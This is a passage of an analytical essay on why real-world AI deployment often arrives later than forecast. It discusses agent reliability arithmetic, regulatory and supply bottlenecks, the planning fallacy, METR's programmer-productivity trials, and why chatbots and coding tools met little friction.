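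Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that access to a product is not the same as use, and that what matters is how long people use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The 76% reported in the other survey is so much higher that the two surveys almost certainly measured different things.

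Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new capabilities now reach users almost instantly, whereas people previously had to wait for computers and internet connections to become affordable. But they think removing this wait has made deployment as a whole only slightly faster. They point out that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million users but about another year to reach 200 million. Its user growth later sped up again.

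In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. They noted that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs and productivity but not to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to forecast later deployment, but not later AI-assisted crime.

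None of this directly shows that forecasters expect deployment too soon. Narayanan and Kapoor say the world in 2027 will be much like 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They mention one person who forecast both capabilities and social effects, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. In 2021 he described how he expected AI to develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded. This suggests that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities, but it doesn't show that he expected them too early.

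### Rare failures

Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of finishing a job of 100 steps is:

0.99^100 = 37%

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the job, it will finish a ten-step demonstration about 90% of the time but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. Someone who sees the demonstration succeed could easily overrate the agent's chances on a full day's work. But this calculation underestimates agents that check their work. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes the 100-step job about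 90% of the time.

An average success rate also leaves out how an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. A company can give the first agent's difficult tasks to its staff, but has to check everything the second one does. To measure the difference, they run each task several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, then:

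consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines consistency with other measures, such as whether an agent copes with rephrased instructions and predicts its own likely errors. Among the 15 agents tested, the least accurate completed 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.69 out of 1 for reliability. The most accurate completed 80% and scored 0.85. The researchers conclude that reliability lags behind accuracy, though the contrast is smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score. The most accurate agent's shortfall was about a quarter of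 the least accurate agent's for accuracy, and about half for reliability. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper* that agents need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time to do high-stakes work unsupervised. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so a forecaster who extends a straight line through past success rates could easily be misled. If an agent took two years to improve from 90% to 99%, the line would reach 99.999% in less than three more months, but the agent would need six more years if each tenfold cut took two years. The researchers admit that they could be wrong, and that a straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in three years.

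### Existing work, rules and supplies

Even a reliable system may speed up only part of a job. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, including two days to read the documents. An AI system that reads them instantly cuts the total to eight days. A forecaster who considers only the reading will greatly overestimate how much faster the insurer can settle claims. Narayanan and Kapoor think such partial speedups are common, because earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks that are easiest to automate, while regulation or other outside limits slow the rest.

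Companies make this worse when they add AI to an old process without changing how they make decisions. Fortune (2025) describes firms where nobody has settled who is accountable for the results, so employees have to judge the output and deal with its errors themselves. Fixing this takes skilled staff. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers, including the tractor maker John Deere, and these engineers help farmers directly with tasks such as deciding how much pesticide to apply.

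The law can delay a product that already works. Doctors may be liable for malpractice if they follow bad advice from a machine, and Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides. Public bodies can cause even longer delays. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor consider legal and institutional changes much less predictable than changes in users' habits, so forecasts that depend on such changes should have wide ranges as well as later dates.

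Physical products also need factories, depots and repair staff. Brooks argues that people assume all this will simply appear once the first few dozen customers are satisfied. AI software needs data centres, which face similar delays. At the end of 2025, the investor David Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that many data centres would fall behind schedule in 2026, but also that people would adopt AI faster. Both predictions can be right, because people can make more use of existing data centres while new ones are delayed.

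### Waiting for the last requirement

Large deployments usually need several things at once, and the slowest sets the date. Suppose a robotaxi service needs a permit, a supply of vehicles and trained staff. Work on all three begins today, each takes two years on average, and each has a constant chance of being ready at any moment. With three under way, the first is ready after an average of two thirds of a year. The second takes another year and the last another two:

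0.67 + 1 + 2 = 3.67 years

If deployment requires three parts that each take two years on average, a forecaster who predicts two years will be about 20 months too early on average. Each part has a 63% chance of being ready within two years, but the chance that all three are is only 25%. This all-steps effect is the reverse of the first-of-many effect, in which a capability arrives as soon as the fastest of several laboratories develops it.

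The size of the delay depends on the assumptions. If each part's timing instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months, the average wait would be 2.4 years. If the same delays and breakthroughs affected all three parts equally, the average would be two years. A forecaster who wrongly assumed that the parts had to follow one another would predict six years, which is much too long.

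Experiments suggest that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. In the 1973 study in which people underrated the chance of at least one success in several draws, Maya Bar-Hillel also tested how they judge the chance that every draw succeeds. Most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, rather than once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. The difference is small, but the same mistake would make a deployment with many requirements seem too likely.

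The planning fallacy, a term that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even their worst-case estimates averaged 49 days.

People in these experiments did not underestimate how long other people would take. The planning fallacy therefore fits the errors of carmakers that promised robotaxis and of businesses that adopted AI more slowly in 2023 than they had planned, but it explains outside forecasters' errors less well. It also doesn't fit the spring of 2026, when American businesses adopted AI faster than they had planned.

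### METR's trials with programmers

METR's 2025 experiment is a rare case in which people recorded predictions of how useful an existing AI tool would be before anyone measured it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, and when AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

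| Source | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| 34 economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. They knew their code very well, including unwritten rules the AI did not know. In separate preliminary tests, AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests the projects required. A forecaster who counted the core as most of the job would have expected AI to save a lot of time.

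All three groups of forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, which fits the premise that deployment comes later than forecast. But they weren't forecasting how many people would use AI, and people can use it even when it doesn't save them time. The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, and many went on using Cursor. Some said it made the work take less effort. The setting was also unusually hard for AI, so the result is weak evidence about people starting a small project from scratch.

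METR's second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group. METR believes the true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

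The original programmers forecast a 24% speedup, which is well within the new interval for the ten who returned. That forecast was clearly wrong for early 2025 but may have been about right by the end of the year. If so, it was less than a year early, a much smaller mistake than the gap between 24% faster and 19% slower suggests.

Later evidence relies on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in the value of their work (all medians). The gap could arise because AI lets people quickly build things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as an elaborate chart for a minor check. METR doubts the size of the gains. Its own staff, who know how wrong the programmers in the first trial were, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Respondents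 also expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, so a repeat of the survey could at least show whether their reported gains match that forecast.

### Products that met little friction

Chatbots and coding agents avoid most of these obstacles. They run on computers and phones that people already own, and a person can check the output before using it.

| Product | Needs new equipment? | Person checks each result? | Needs official approval? | Forecasts |
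|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and coding agents | No, for the user | Usually | Rarely | Mixed for users and code, too low for revenue |
| AI for reading medical scans | Little | Usually | Yes | Fall in demand for radiologists did not happen |
| Robotaxis | Yes | No | Yes | Company promises far too early |

Programmers changed their habits quickly once AI coding tools improved. *November Inflection*, on Martin Fowler's programming website, says that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made many harder coding problems manageable in late 2025. Many people were too busy to try them until the Christmas holiday. One programmer it quotes, Adam Tornhill, stopped writing code by hand that year after almost four decades. These accounts come from enthusiasts, but they show that obstacles to adoption can be small when a tool requires only a download and a free week.

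AI companies themselves are an even more favourable setting. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research this represents. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI did nothing for the other half. A standard economic model then gives:

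8^0.5 = 2.8

On these assumptions, each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. Research also needs computing power, so the overall pace rises by a smaller factor, perhaps 1.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and the gain could be less than twofold if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Anthropic said in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Even where almost nothing delays adoption, an eightfold increase in one part of the work speeds up the whole by much less.

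Forecasters who expect the same delays for every AI product will predict some deployments too late. For example, a forecaster who doubled every expected wait because of Waymo's delays would have moved the AI Digest survey's forecast of $16 billion in revenue from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Revenue was already almost twice that by the end of 2025.
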